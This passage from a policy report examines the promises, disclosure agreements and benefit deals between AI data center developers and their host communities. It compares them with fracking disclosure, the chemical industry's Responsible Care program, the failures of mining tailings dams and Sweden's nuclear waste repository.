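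The promises also do not always cover partners and contractors, Saxena notes. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state economic development agency. Huamani reports that companies often use a code name to hide their identity and let a separate developer deal with the town. In Saline Township, for example, a ban on Amazon's or OpenAI's own confidentiality agreements would not have made Related Digital, the developer, name its customer.

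Amazon has not said whether it will release governments from agreements they already signed, according to Novaknown. The filename of Pima County's agreement gives an end date of March 1, 2028, so the county may still be bound by it.

Ending an NDA allows officials to speak but does not require them to. A council that wants a data center may still choose to keep quiet about it. Residents would gain more from the mandatory notice LeRoy proposes, which would name the building's user.

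### Getting hold of the agreements

Residents may struggle to find the terms even after their officials have signed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes searching blog posts and local news for hints that a city had negotiated with a developer, then looking for the contract. The researchers found only one completed agreement posted publicly, Lancaster's. They wrote in August 2026 that they had needed public records requests for only some of the eight contracts, though their later comparison relied on nine such requests.

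Public records laws worked for these researchers, who had months to search and knew what they were looking for. A resident with 12 days' notice of a hearing, the median in Miklian's sample of news reports, will rarely get an answer to a records request in time. The contracts are also more useful to other towns than to the one that signed, which can no longer change the terms. A council about to negotiate can learn from Frederick County's noise limit or Lancaster's letter of credit only if it can read them.

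Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Chris Van Hollen, spent much of 2026 investigating data centers and also had trouble getting answers. Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026) reports that companies did not answer the senators' questions about their contracts with electric utilities, including the rates they pay. Without those rates, it is hard to tell whether other customers are subsidizing a data center. In March, Blumenthal asked utility regulators in all 50 states for documents about secrecy agreements that hide data centers' energy and water use (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Investigates Big Tech's Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*).

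The senators published their report in October. Its main argument, according to Popli (2026) in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*, is that large technology companies mislead the public about costs and benefits. The senators wrote that companies had used NDAs to exclude the public, sought tax breaks aggressively and failed to cover the full cost of expanding the grid. Many companies had advertised construction jobs but would not tell the senators how many permanent jobs they create, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*. The few that answered reported about one job per megawatt, or about 100 at a 100-megawatt data center.

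Warren said in a press release, which Targeted News Service carried on October 9, that companies "Will Continue Using NDAs". Amazon had said a week earlier that it would stop using them. The senators may have been relying on earlier answers or referring to companies that had made no such promise.

These senators belonged to the minority party, which generally cannot force a company to answer. A state utility regulator has more power because it can demand a contract before it approves the rates. It can also act on figures that the public never sees. But when the figures are confidential, residents cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job, and in the fracking study, public attention seemed to be what made companies more careful.

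### Who publishes water and power figures, and who checks them

Getting a data center's water and electricity use published is usually harder than measuring it. Utilities already meter both for billing, unless the site has its own wells or power plant. The readings therefore come from someone other than the company, unlike a fracking company's list of chemicals.

The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep *The Oregonian* from learning how much water Google's data centers there used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city dropped the case in 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Google then began to publish water figures for individual data center sites. One newspaper's persistence therefore led to disclosure in many other towns, but it did not by itself limit how much water Google could use in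 any of them.

Companies still differ in how much they disclose. Google has published water use by location, and Meta has published both water and electricity use by location. Others have mainly given regional or company-wide totals. Companies that rent out data centers are often less well known, so they have less of a reputation to protect and less reason to publish anything.

Amazon has promised to publish its energy use, water use and share of carbon-free power every year, with the first figures due by October 2027, according to Inside the Suits. How useful the figures are to a host community depends on whether Amazon breaks them down by site. If a company's data centers used 5 billion gallons of water a year in total, a site that used 300,000 gallons a day could double its use and raise the published total by only about 2 percent.

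Outside checking is also uneven. An auditor may confirm a company's total without looking closely at any particular building. Few host communities have an independent verifier like the one in Pima County's agreement, and that verifier checks only renewable energy. A town that supplies a company's water can compare the company's figure with its own meter readings, but residents can't if the town keeps those readings confidential.

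Governments could require standard reports. The European Union began to collect energy and water data from larger data centers in 2024, but it designed the system to publish totals, not figures for individual buildings. In the United States, Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in March that contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential. Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have since announced that they secured mandatory reporting of data centers' energy use. Those reports would help a federal agency plan the grid even if the agency published only national totals, but they would help a town only if it could look up its own data center.

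### What made disclosure work

The cases differ in who had to report and who could use the result:

| Disclosure | Mandatory? | Standard format? | Outside check? | Reader able to act? | Effect on conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fracking forms under state rules | Yes | Yes, and easier to use over time | Partly: public agencies and others tested the streams | Yes: local press, campaigners, investors and regulators | Less pollution per well |
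| Voluntary fracking disclosures | No | Partly | No | Yes, but with incomplete information | Not measured separately |
| Extractive payments | Yes, once a country joins | Yes | Yes: an administrator compares the figures | Often not | Mixed |
| Amazon's planned annual figures | No | Amazon decides | Utilities could compare their own readings | Only if Amazon reports by site | Too early to know |

A reader who can act on the information is probably the hardest feature to replace. Disclosures of payments by oil, gas and mining companies often have the other three features, but their results are still mixed. The fracking disclosure rules had no thorough outside check on the forms, but they worked best where a newspaper or campaign group could use the information. A mandate matters mainly because it brings in companies that would rather not report, and a standard format lets a small newspaper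 or volunteer group compare companies.

Miklian found that journalists picked up data center projects later in counties with fewer news outlets, so disclosure is likely to do least where developers already get the least attention. Those counties would do better to attach a consequence to the disclosed number in advance. For example, if a permit set an automatic charge for exceeding a water limit, the utility would have to act on the reading even if nobody else in the county noticed it.

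## What AI companies have promised host communities on their own terms

In 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta made public promises to the places that host their data centers. Each company chose its own wording and can change it, because it didn't have to negotiate the terms with a particular government, unlike the developers in Lancaster and Pima County. But the promises apply in many places, including counties that could never have bargained for them, and a regulator can sometimes turn a public promise into a rule.

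### Promises about electricity bills

The companies have promised more about electricity prices than about any other issue. Data centers can raise those prices in two ways. A utility may have to build power lines and substations for a data center, and it often spreads the cost over all its customers. In seven states on the PJM grid, which serves much of the eastern United States, customers are covering $4.4 billion of upgrades to serve data centers from 2022 to 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Data centers also increase demand for electricity, which pushes up its market price.

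Microsoft went first, on January 13, promising in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) to ask utilities and their regulators to "set our rates high enough to cover the electricity costs for our datacenters". Customers rarely ask for higher rates, and outsiders can check whether Microsoft keeps its promise by seeing which side it takes when a regulator considers new rates. But the promise covers only data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, not those it rents.

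A week later, OpenAI promised in *Stargate Community* (2026) that each campus in Stargate, its program of very large data centers, would pay its own way on energy and have a plan that reflects local concerns. The method varies by site, and OpenAI lists options such as funding new power plants or using less electricity when the grid is strained, but does not commit to any one of them everywhere. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both companies' plans were unclear. OpenAI also relies on its partners to keep the promise. In Wisconsin, for example, Oracle and the developer Vantage are supposed to cover the full cost of new power infrastructure through a special electricity rate.

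Anthropic's promise is the most ambitious. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) dates it to February 11. In *Covering electricity price increases*, the company promises to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need. Until it has brought enough new power online, it will also "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects".

If a data center raises the market price of electricity by $1 per megawatt-hour and other customers in the region use 50 million megawatt-hours a year, those customers pay $50 million more each year, even if the data center's owner has paid for every new wire. Anthropic would owe them that $50 million under its promise, but the promise includes no formula for estimating the amount and doesn't specify who would receive the money. It also excludes leased space in existing data centers, where Anthropic is only "exploring further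 ways" to deal with its effect on prices. This exception is important because Anthropic gets much of its computing power from other companies.

On March 4 President Trump proclaimed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *"Good-Neighbor" Commitments for Data Centers* lists the signers as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new power they need and pay for all the upgrades required to deliver it. They also promise to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not". This last promise matters because an AI company could abandon a data center after the utility has built a power plant for it, leaving other customers to pay for the plant.

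The proclamation sets no penalty, deadline or way to check compliance, and it describes the negotiations over rates as voluntary. *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* (Merino, 2026) reports that the White House added nearly 200 signers at an event on July 23. Many were utilities, and some of them expected to change little. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), a White House collection of supportive statements, the utility Indiana Michigan Power described its signature as "reaffirming the approach it is already taking".

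In its Data Center Commitment, published on October 2, Amazon describes the prices it pays as "sufficient to cover both the energy and infrastructure improvements that may be required". As Inside the Suits points out, most of the commitment is in the present tense, so it partly describes what the company believes it already does.

### Promises about water, taxes and local spending

Microsoft has promised to put back more water than its data centers withdraw, in the same water districts. It also aims to improve its "water-use intensity" by 40 percent by 2030. Intensity usually means the water used per unit of electricity the computers consume, so if Microsoft doubled its computing, it could meet this target and still use 20 percent more water. Microsoft also offers to pay for any water-system upgrades its data centers require, which may matter more to a town with old pipes. It is spending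 more than $25 million on water and sewer improvements near Leesburg, Virginia.

Google's water promise involves more money but is less specific about location. Willson (2026), in *Google vows $500M for local water projects amid data center push*, reports that Google aims to replenish more water than it consumes for cooling by 2030. Meta has said that it invested more than $550 million in water and wastewater systems, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon's answer to data center backlash*. Meta's statement describes past spending and doesn't commit it to anything further.

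The tax promises are easier for a town to use. Microsoft has said it won't ask local governments to lower their property tax rates for it. Google has promised to pay full property taxes on the land and buildings at its new campuses, according to ABC News' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026). Neither promise covers state sales tax exemptions, and Google's leaves out the chips and servers, which can be worth far more than the building.

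There is some evidence that Google will drop a request for a tax break under pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota*, protests twice delayed a council vote on a 200-acre project. Google shrank the project, dropped its request for an $80 million tax break and won approval, although some residents still opposed it. The town didn't need a contract for this concession, because Google could not get the tax break unless the town granted it.

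Amazon's most prominent promise was to spend more than $1 billion over five years in the places where it operates, including on community college courses, training in skilled trades and energy upgrades for more than 30,000 homes. But D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash* that Amazon had already spent more than $1 billion in such communities over the previous three years. If both figures are close to $1 billion and count the same kinds of spending, the annual amount will fall from about $333 million to $200 million. Amazon expects to make $220 billion in capital investments in 2026.

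Garman (2026), the head of Amazon's cloud business, announced the program in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose*, a post that also attacked local restrictions. He warned that more than 100 proposed moratoriums could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. He also argued that the average Amazon data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, but that average is of little use to a town whose data center uses far more.

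Amazon made a less prominent but more exact promise that backup generators at new sites will meet Tier 4, the strictest federal standard for diesel exhaust. Its plan to publish annual water figures is not entirely new, because it had already released its first global total, 2.5 billion gallons in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*.

Google and Meta have also made promises to particular places. On November 19, *Building the right way* (Bowman, 2026) announced new grants in The Dalles, Oregon, where Google has operated for 20 years. Two weeks later, Google's *We’re announcing new energy, infrastructure, and community investments in Columbia County, Georgia* (2026) announced both a $17 billion campus and funding for local energy programs. In Indiana, Meta will give $1 million a year for 20 years to a fund that helps families with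 their energy bills. The $20 million total is 0.2 percent of the cost of the $10 billion data center Meta is building there.

This table applies the five tests to one important promise from each company, and to the White House pledge:

| Promise | Specific? | Costly? | Can outsiders check it? | Penalty? | Lasting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft: seek rates that cover its costs | Partly: no amounts | Yes, where current rates are too low | Partly: rate cases are public, but many contracts are not | No | No: Microsoft expects its plans to "evolve" |
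| OpenAI: pay its own way on energy | No: the method varies by site | Depends on the site | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic: cover price increases | Partly: 100 percent of upgrades, but no formula for price effects | Yes | Hard: it depends on an estimate | No | No |
| Amazon: Tier 4 generators at new sites | Yes | Somewhat | Yes: air permits state the tier | Only if a permit requires it | No: Amazon can change its policy for later sites |
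| Google: full property tax on land and buildings | Yes | Yes, where it could have had a tax break | Yes: through tax records | No | No: Google can change its policy for later campuses |
| Meta: $1 million a year in Indiana | Yes | Yes, but small | Yes: the fund knows what it receives | None announced | Yes, if Meta keeps paying for 20 years |
| White House pledge | Partly: no amounts or dates | Yes, where current rates are too low | Partly | No | No |

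### What residents could do about a broken promise

A resident usually can't sue over a promise on a company's website, because there is no contract. A state attorney general might argue that a false promise misled the public, but vaguer wording makes that harder to prove. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies that "broad principles preserve operational flexibility", but adds that communities and regulators give more weight to specific benchmarks.

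Residents do have some other options:

- **Microsoft or Google seeks a tax break it promised not to seek.** Residents can press the council to refuse, and the broken promise would help their case.
- **Amazon proposes dirtier generators.** The application for an air permit would reveal it, and residents could object before the state grants the permit.
- **Meta stops paying into the Indiana fund.** The fund would notice immediately, but it could sue only if Meta had signed an enforceable agreement.
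- **Electricity bills rise near an OpenAI or Anthropic data center.** Residents can complain to the state utility commission. They would have to show that the data center caused the increase, and the commission regulates the utility rather than the AI company.
- **A company breaks the White House pledge.** The pledge gives residents no procedure for complaining, so they would again have to go to the commission.

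Clear breaches are hard to find so far, partly because most of the promises are less than a year old. In their October report, the Democratic senators accused companies of underpaying for the grid, while Amazon blames rising bills mainly on the grid's age. The contracts that could help settle the question are often confidential. Sam Burleigh, who helped found a group of data center opponents in rural Pennsylvania, called the companies' commitments "propaganda", according to Huamani.

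### When a promise becomes a tariff

A company's promise about electricity prices becomes binding when a utility writes it into a tariff, its official list of prices and conditions, and the state commission approves the tariff after hearing evidence. The utility then has to charge the data center those prices, even if the company removes the promise from its website.

Indiana Michigan Power has a tariff of this kind for customers that need at least 70 megawatts at one site. Inside the Suits reports that each must sign a contract for at least 12 years and pay every month for at least 80 percent of its reserved capacity or its highest recent demand, whichever is greater. A company that reserved 500 megawatts and used only 100 would still pay for 400. It would also owe a fee if it cut its reservation by more than 20 percent. The tariff passes all five tests for one promise in the White House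 pledge, that companies will pay for power whether or not they use it.

But Indiana's regulators approved these terms in February 2025, a year before the pledge. In October 2026 Amazon publicized its guarantee to pay for at least 80 percent of its projected demand in the utility's territory. The guarantee is real, but any data center of that size there has to give it. Amazon also claims to cover 100 percent of its electricity costs, which is harder to assess because a minimum bill does not show whether the price is high enough to cover those costs.

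In other states the pledge came before the rule, and officials are trying to use it. *NC leaders push Duke Energy* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that when Duke Energy signed in July, North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, and attorney general, Jeff Jackson, called on the utility to make its promise enforceable. Oklahoma Gas & Electric linked its signature to a tariff it had already proposed. Microsoft supports a proposed rate for "Very Large Customers" in Wisconsin, which is some evidence that it is keeping its word. NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, saw the pledge as a chance to expand discussions it had already begun.

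Congress tried to go further with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have set a federal standard for utilities to recover the full cost of grid upgrades from the large data centers that need them. The House passed it 417–3 on September 16, but it failed in the Senate two weeks later, when 57 senators voted to take it up and it needed 60. Amazon published its own commitment two days after the Senate vote. The bill might not have changed much in states that already had strong tariffs. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" a change already under way, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026). It would have mattered more in states without strong tariffs, where customers now depend on the companies' promises.

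A public promise can still help in these states. A company that has said it wants to pay its full costs will find it embarrassing to argue against a tariff that requires this, and consumer advocates can quote the promise in the hearing. But the commission still has to set the rate, and someone needs the time and expertise to argue for a high one.

### Gifts and the charge of bribery

Developers are also offering host communities things that have little to do with a data center's effects. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, reports these examples:

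| Place | Offer | From |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saline, Michigan | $10 million toward a better recreation center, including a waterfall and a lazy river | OpenAI, Oracle and other companies |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | $50,000 bonuses for teachers | Meta |
| Ellis County, Texas | $15 million for an animal shelter | Compass Datacenters |
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | $10,000 for every household, if the project goes ahead | NorthPoint Development, which wants to build for Amazon |

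Some politicians encourage this. Maryland's energy office told counties to draw up "wish lists" for developers, and in October President Trump urged companies to pay communities a "dividend" if they wanted their data centers to be popular.

The argument for such payments is that a data center's neighbors put up with noise, traffic and new power lines while most of the benefits go elsewhere, and a payment gives them some of the gains. If the project is going to be built anyway, neighbors who turn down the money will have the same disruption without compensation. The offer in Hazle Township is also public and goes to every household, unlike a secret payment to an official.

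Some residents there have nevertheless called it a bribe. The strongest evidence for their view is that each household would get the same $10,000, whether it is next to the site or miles away. Compensation would normally be larger for the people who suffer most. A flat payment is better suited to winning over a majority, who could then outvote the few households closest to the fans. It also puts the most pressure on families who badly need the money. The fact that the payment depends on approval is weaker evidence, since nobody would need compensation if the data center weren't built.

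The recreation center doesn't fit either description very well. It belongs to the city of Saline, while the data center is in Saline Township, which has its own government. The city had no vote on the township's zoning, so the gift could not have been payment for one, and the city's residents aren't the data center's closest neighbors. The gift may improve OpenAI's reputation in the area, but it does not reduce any of the harms the township's residents complained about.

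A similar argument arose over British wind farms, whose developers often pay into a fund for nearby villages. *Good Neighbours, Public Relations and Bribes* (2010), by Noel Cass, Gordon Walker and Patrick Devine-Wright, found that people disagreed about whether such a fund was a neighborly gesture, fair payment for hosting the turbines or an attempt to buy support. Suspicion is understandable when a developer sets the amount itself and offers it while the council is still considering the application. Mhairi Aitken, who also studied these funds, argued in 2010 that official guidelines would help. A payment that every developer makes at a standard rate looks less like an attempt to win over one village.

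In 2019, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a council in Gloucestershire should have ignored a developer's promise to give 4 percent of a wind turbine's turnover to a local fund. The council had approved the turbine partly because of that promise, but the court held that the money had nothing to do with the use of the land and that a developer can't buy planning permission. American local governments have more freedom to trade approval for money, as the benefits agreements show, so residents there have less legal protection against a council that approves a project for too little money.

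A town that wants compensation without the appearance of a bribe could set the payments by ordinance before any developer applies. The amount could depend on a household's distance from the site, and households could receive it even if they oppose the project. A developer would then have no reason to offer more to the loudest critics, and residents could argue about noise and water without risking their payment.

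### The chemical industry's pledge

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge resembles Responsible Care, a program the chemical industry created after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and communicating with their neighbors. But in the early years, companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

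In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the program with other chemical companies, using the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. After accounting for the fact that some parts of the industry pollute more than others, they found that members improved more slowly than nonmembers. They concluded that without explicit penalties, companies could benefit from the program's good reputation while leaving the work to others.

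Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, also found that membership led to more pollution than there would otherwise have been. But in a separate study, they found that membership reduced accidents. Accidents are sudden and visible, and one company's disaster damages the whole industry, so members may have had more reason to keep that part of the promise.

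Responsible Care is an imperfect comparison for data centers because it had well over a hundred members, many unknown to the public, while the first seven signers of the White House pledge are famous and campaigners watch each of them. The risk is greater now that the pledge has more than 200 signers, because a little-known developer can claim the same commitment as Microsoft without changing its contracts. *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* (Moon, 2026) describes the pledge as non-binding.

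The chemical association, now called the American Chemistry Council, tightened Responsible Care in the 2000s by requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems and to publicly report performance figures. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing pollution, but does not limit how much it may emit.

An audit of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge could have the same weakness if it checked only whether each signer had a policy on electricity costs. A useful audit would compare what a data center pays its utility with what the utility spends to serve it. A state commission could then change the rate if the two don't match.

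## How local consent has dealt with rare, catastrophic risks in mining and nuclear power

Neighbors forced some pulp mills to clean up because they could smell the pollution. The harm that AI safety commitments are meant to prevent may never happen, only specialists can judge how likely it is, and most of its victims could live far from any data center. Dams that hold mine waste and stores of nuclear waste also pose risks of rare disasters that only specialists can assess, and local people have had some say over these sites for decades. A dam that will collapse next year can look exactly like one that will stand for a century. But the people below a dam are first in its path, so they have more reason to ask about safety than people near a data center, whose risks could fall mostly on strangers.

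### Two dams that had passed inspection

A tailings dam holds back the wet, ground-up rock left after a mine extracts the metal. Mines often build the dam from the same waste and raise it year by year. Waste saturated with water can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction.

The Fundão dam in Minas Gerais, Brazil, held about 55 million cubic meters of waste and belonged to Samarco, a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP. On November 5, 2015, it collapsed, killing 19 people and destroying the village of Bento Rodrigues. The mud flowed down the Doce River to the Atlantic, passing through dozens of municipalities that had never had a say over the dam.

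Samarco had an excellent reputation before its dam collapsed. The magazine *Exame* had named it Brazil's best mining company for five years, according to Mongabay's *One of Brazil's worst environmental crimes questions whether the country's environmental policies* (2015). Samarco's *Bento Rodrigues, 2015* cites an audit from July 2015, four months before the collapse, that found the dam stable.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2015) quotes a campaign group as saying that residents had reported risks for years and that Samarco never prepared an emergency plan a prosecutor had required. No alarm sounded when the dam broke. Residents could not have checked the water pressure inside the wall, but they could have checked whether the village had a siren and had practiced an evacuation. Samarco's community relations protected its standing but did not lead to even these simple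 precautions.

On January 25, 2019, another Vale dam collapsed near Brumadinho, in the same state. The Church of England, whose pension fund invests in mining, puts the death toll at 272. Most of the dead were Vale's own workers and contractors, so even people who worked below the dam every day had not known enough to stay away.

This dam had a certificate too. According to Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*, the German testing company TÜV SÜD signed off on a detailed audit in June 2018. Vale then hired another firm, Tractebel, for the certification due in September. Tractebel's inspectors refused to approve the dam, so Vale rehired TÜV SÜD, which certified it.

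Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor, the strength of the material divided by the forces pushing it to slide, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's own analysis gave a factor below the required minimum, and an inquiry that Vale commissioned found that TÜV SÜD had lowered the minimum until the dam passed. The scientific article TÜV SÜD cited was never intended to set minimum factors, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Der Dammbruch von Brumadinho*. The inquiry also found that TÜV SÜD had a conflict of interest because it did other consulting work for Vale.

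TÜV SÜD replied that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. Criminal responsibility is still unsettled, and prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their investigation in late 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

A dam's safety certificate means little if the company can keep looking for a firm that will sign it. Suppose each competent firm has an 80 percent chance of refusing to certify an unsafe dam, and that firms decide independently. A company that asks one firm has a 20 percent chance of getting a certificate. If it can ask up to three, the chance rises to 49 percent. A rule that sends the first refusal straight to the regulator would bring it back to 20 percent. Residents who see only the final certificate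 can't tell how many firms the company asked.

### Juukan Gorge and the price of objecting

A community can also sign away its power to object before it knows what it will need to oppose. The Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people (PKKP) are the traditional owners of Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, where two rock shelters held evidence of human life going back 46,000 years. In May 2020 Rio Tinto blew up the shelters to reach higher-grade iron ore, which was legal because the state had given permission. Nobody died, but the loss was as irreversible as a dam failure, and local people had known what was at stake.

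Carol Meredith, chief executive of the PKKP's corporation, told a parliamentary inquiry that the PKKP's agreement with Rio Tinto prevented them from asking the federal government for an emergency halt unless they first asked the company's permission and gave 30 days' notice. Rio Tinto's lawyers also warned them that a gag clause barred them from speaking publicly (Common Dreams, 2020). The PKKP learned of the planned blast little more than a week before it happened, so they could not have given 30 days' notice even if the company had agreed.

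The payments from the mine also gave the PKKP a reason to stay quiet about its worst effects. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that they faced a threat of losing their benefits if they sought federal intervention.

The Australian parliamentary inquiry's final report, *A Way Forward* (2021), called Juukan Gorge an extreme example of destruction that continues elsewhere in the country. It recommended that traditional owners have a right to withhold consent. Rio Tinto's chief executive and two other senior managers lost their jobs after shareholders demanded action. *Critical reflections on the Juukan Gorge parliamentary inquiry*, however, concludes that systemic change in the wider industry is improbable.

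A community could avoid the PKKP's position with a short contract clause that lets it speak publicly about safety and go to a court or regulator at any time, without giving notice or risking its payments. The community would also learn something about a company that refused to sign such a clause.

### Investors and the tailings standard

After Brumadinho, the mining industry adopted its first global standard for tailings dams, the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in August 2020. Investors led by the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds developed it with the industry's main association and the United Nations Environment Programme.

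The standard requires a company to make a senior executive accountable for its dams and have independent specialists review the most dangerous ones. The company must also publish safety information and prepare for emergencies with the people who live below the dams. It still appoints the reviewers, so the standard does not fully solve the problem at Brumadinho. The Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* describes plans for a separate institute to oversee independent audits, including at mine sites.

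Disclosure improved quickly after investors wrote to listed mining companies asking about their dams. The answers went into a public database covering 1,853 facilities owned by 105 companies, according to the Church of England. Residents could look up a dam above their town, in many cases for the first time.

Compliance has been slower to spread. Net Zero Investor's *Investors worth $25trn push back on 'laggard' mining companies* reports that 77 major companies had committed to the standard and 126 smaller ones had not. The main penalty is also mild. Mining Weekly's *CoE to vote against mining company chairs over dam safety* reports that the Church of England said it would vote against the chairs of companies that did not commit. Such votes give investors no influence over a mine without public shareholders.

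The standard came about because of both the Brumadinho disaster and investors. The collapse of Samarco's dam in 2015 had caused enormous damage but led to nothing comparable. Brumadinho killed far more people, and Vale was involved both times, which made it hard for shareholders to treat the first collapse as an accident. In the Church of England's *Investors voice support for first Global Tailings Review*, two leaders of the investor group wrote that people had called for a global standard "for decades" and that needing Brumadinho to get one was tragic.

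Communities seem to have played a smaller part in the change than investors did. Residents near Samarco's dam had complained but got no emergency plan, while investors got answers from 45 of the 50 largest listed mining companies. Much of this account comes from the investors, who have reason to emphasize their own role, but no town's refusal to host a dam appears to have forced the change.

### Sweden pays for its critics

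Sweden's nuclear companies have to isolate about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel for at least 100,000 years. Their jointly owned waste company, SKB, plans to seal it in 6,000 canisters with copper shells 5 centimeters thick, surround them with a clay that swells when wet, and bury them about 470 meters down in the bedrock at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. Building, filling and closing the repository will take about 70 years, so the people who voted on it will not live to learn whether the canisters last.

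Östhammar had a real veto, because Sweden's Environmental Code normally bars the national government from allowing a nuclear facility unless the local council approves. The government can override a refusal only if the project is exceptionally important to the country and has no suitable alternative. The environment ministry (Miljödepartementet) memorandum *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022) notes that a municipality has no veto under the separate law on nuclear activities, and that SKB investigated sites only where the municipality had agreed.

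Östhammar also had money to examine the plans. Reactor owners pay fees into a national Nuclear Waste Fund, which reimburses municipalities for reviewing a proposed repository and informing residents about it. In 1995 Östhammar set up its own review organization of politicians and civil servants, which has included members from every party on the council. Politicians therefore had 25 years to learn about the plans before they voted.

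From 2005 to 2017 the fund also paid environmental groups. The rules described in the ministry's memorandum cap this support at 3.5 million kronor a year for all groups together. Thirteen years at that maximum would cost about 46 million kronor, or 0.03 percent of the repository's estimated cost of 150 billion kronor.

### The dispute over copper

The critics focused on the copper canisters. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, began an experiment that appeared to show copper corroding in water without oxygen, roughly the conditions deep underground. SKB disputed his results for decades. According to the campaign site nonuclear.se, independent methods eventually confirmed them.

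On January 23, 2018, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, which regulates nuclear safety, advised the government to approve SKB's application. The same day, the Land and Environment Court (2018) advised approving the repository only if SKB first produced more evidence about the canisters. The court listed five uncertainties, including corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting, and hydrogen making the metal brittle. These were so serious that it could not conclude that the repository met the legal limit on risk.

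The two bodies disagreed partly because they had different jobs. The regulator approves a nuclear facility in stages and can ask for more evidence at each one. The court had to give its opinion on the evidence already available and ruled that it could not count research SKB promised to do later. It also had to weigh the testimony and written arguments of SKB's opponents alongside the company's 900-page safety analysis. A corrosion specialist with no vote in Östhammar could therefore raise an objection that the company had to answer.

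The ruling may have changed the timing of the work more than its content. In SKB's *Two statements on the spent fuel repository*, the company's licensing manager said SKB had already planned to produce the material for a later safety report and would now finish it sooner. The earlier date still mattered because Östhammar and the government could review the new evidence while they could still refuse the project, rather than after they had approved it.

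SKB submitted the extra evidence in 2019, and the regulator found that it strengthened the case for approval. That autumn, SKB dug up copper parts that had spent about twenty years in hot clay in its underground laboratory. MKG, an office set up by environmental groups to review nuclear waste plans, argued in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that the copper showed extensive corrosion and pitting, contrary to SKB's assumptions. The regulator was still reviewing the experiment when Östhammar's council met on October 13, 2020.

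A local environmental group asked the council to wait, but the council voted 38 to 7 for the repository, with three abstentions. The council wrote that it relied on the regulator's judgment about the canisters (Östhammar Municipality, *Kallelse och ärendelista*, 2020). The vice mayor, Margareta Widén Berggren, argued that "new research results will always come forward" and that the regulator would do what was necessary.

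She had a point, since a council that waits for every experiment to finish will never vote. But Östhammar could have waited for the regulator's answer before voting, probably with little delay to the project and perhaps with none. The regulator told the government in October 2021 that the results were in line with earlier findings and with conventional science on copper, and the government did not approve the repository until January 2022.

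The council used its leverage more effectively on a question it understood better: who would be responsible for the repository after SKB closed it. Östhammar refused to accept that responsibility, and the court agreed that somebody had to settle the matter. In June 2020, four months before the vote, parliament clarified in law that the state was responsible. The council also wanted SKB to offer soundproofing to everyone along the truck routes, including owners of holiday homes, but SKB would offer it only to permanent residents.

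After the vote, outside scrutiny became harder to fund. In a 2022 memorandum, the ministry proposed that the fund support environmental groups again, but the government refused. According to *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar*, a report by parliament's defense committee (Försvarsutskottet), the government argued that the process had entered a more technical stage and that municipalities could keep the public informed. Independent specialists are arguably most useful at a technical stage. The Government of Sweden has reported that it also closed its independent advisory council on nuclear waste because the repository now had a license.

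The regulator still has to approve a new safety report before each stage of the project. It was reviewing one in April 2026, and SKB hoped to start blasting underground in 2027, according to Lokala säkerhetsnämnden's *Protokoll* (2026), the minutes of a local safety board. Östhammar can comment, but it has no second veto. Towns with data centers lose leverage in the same way once they have granted the last permit.

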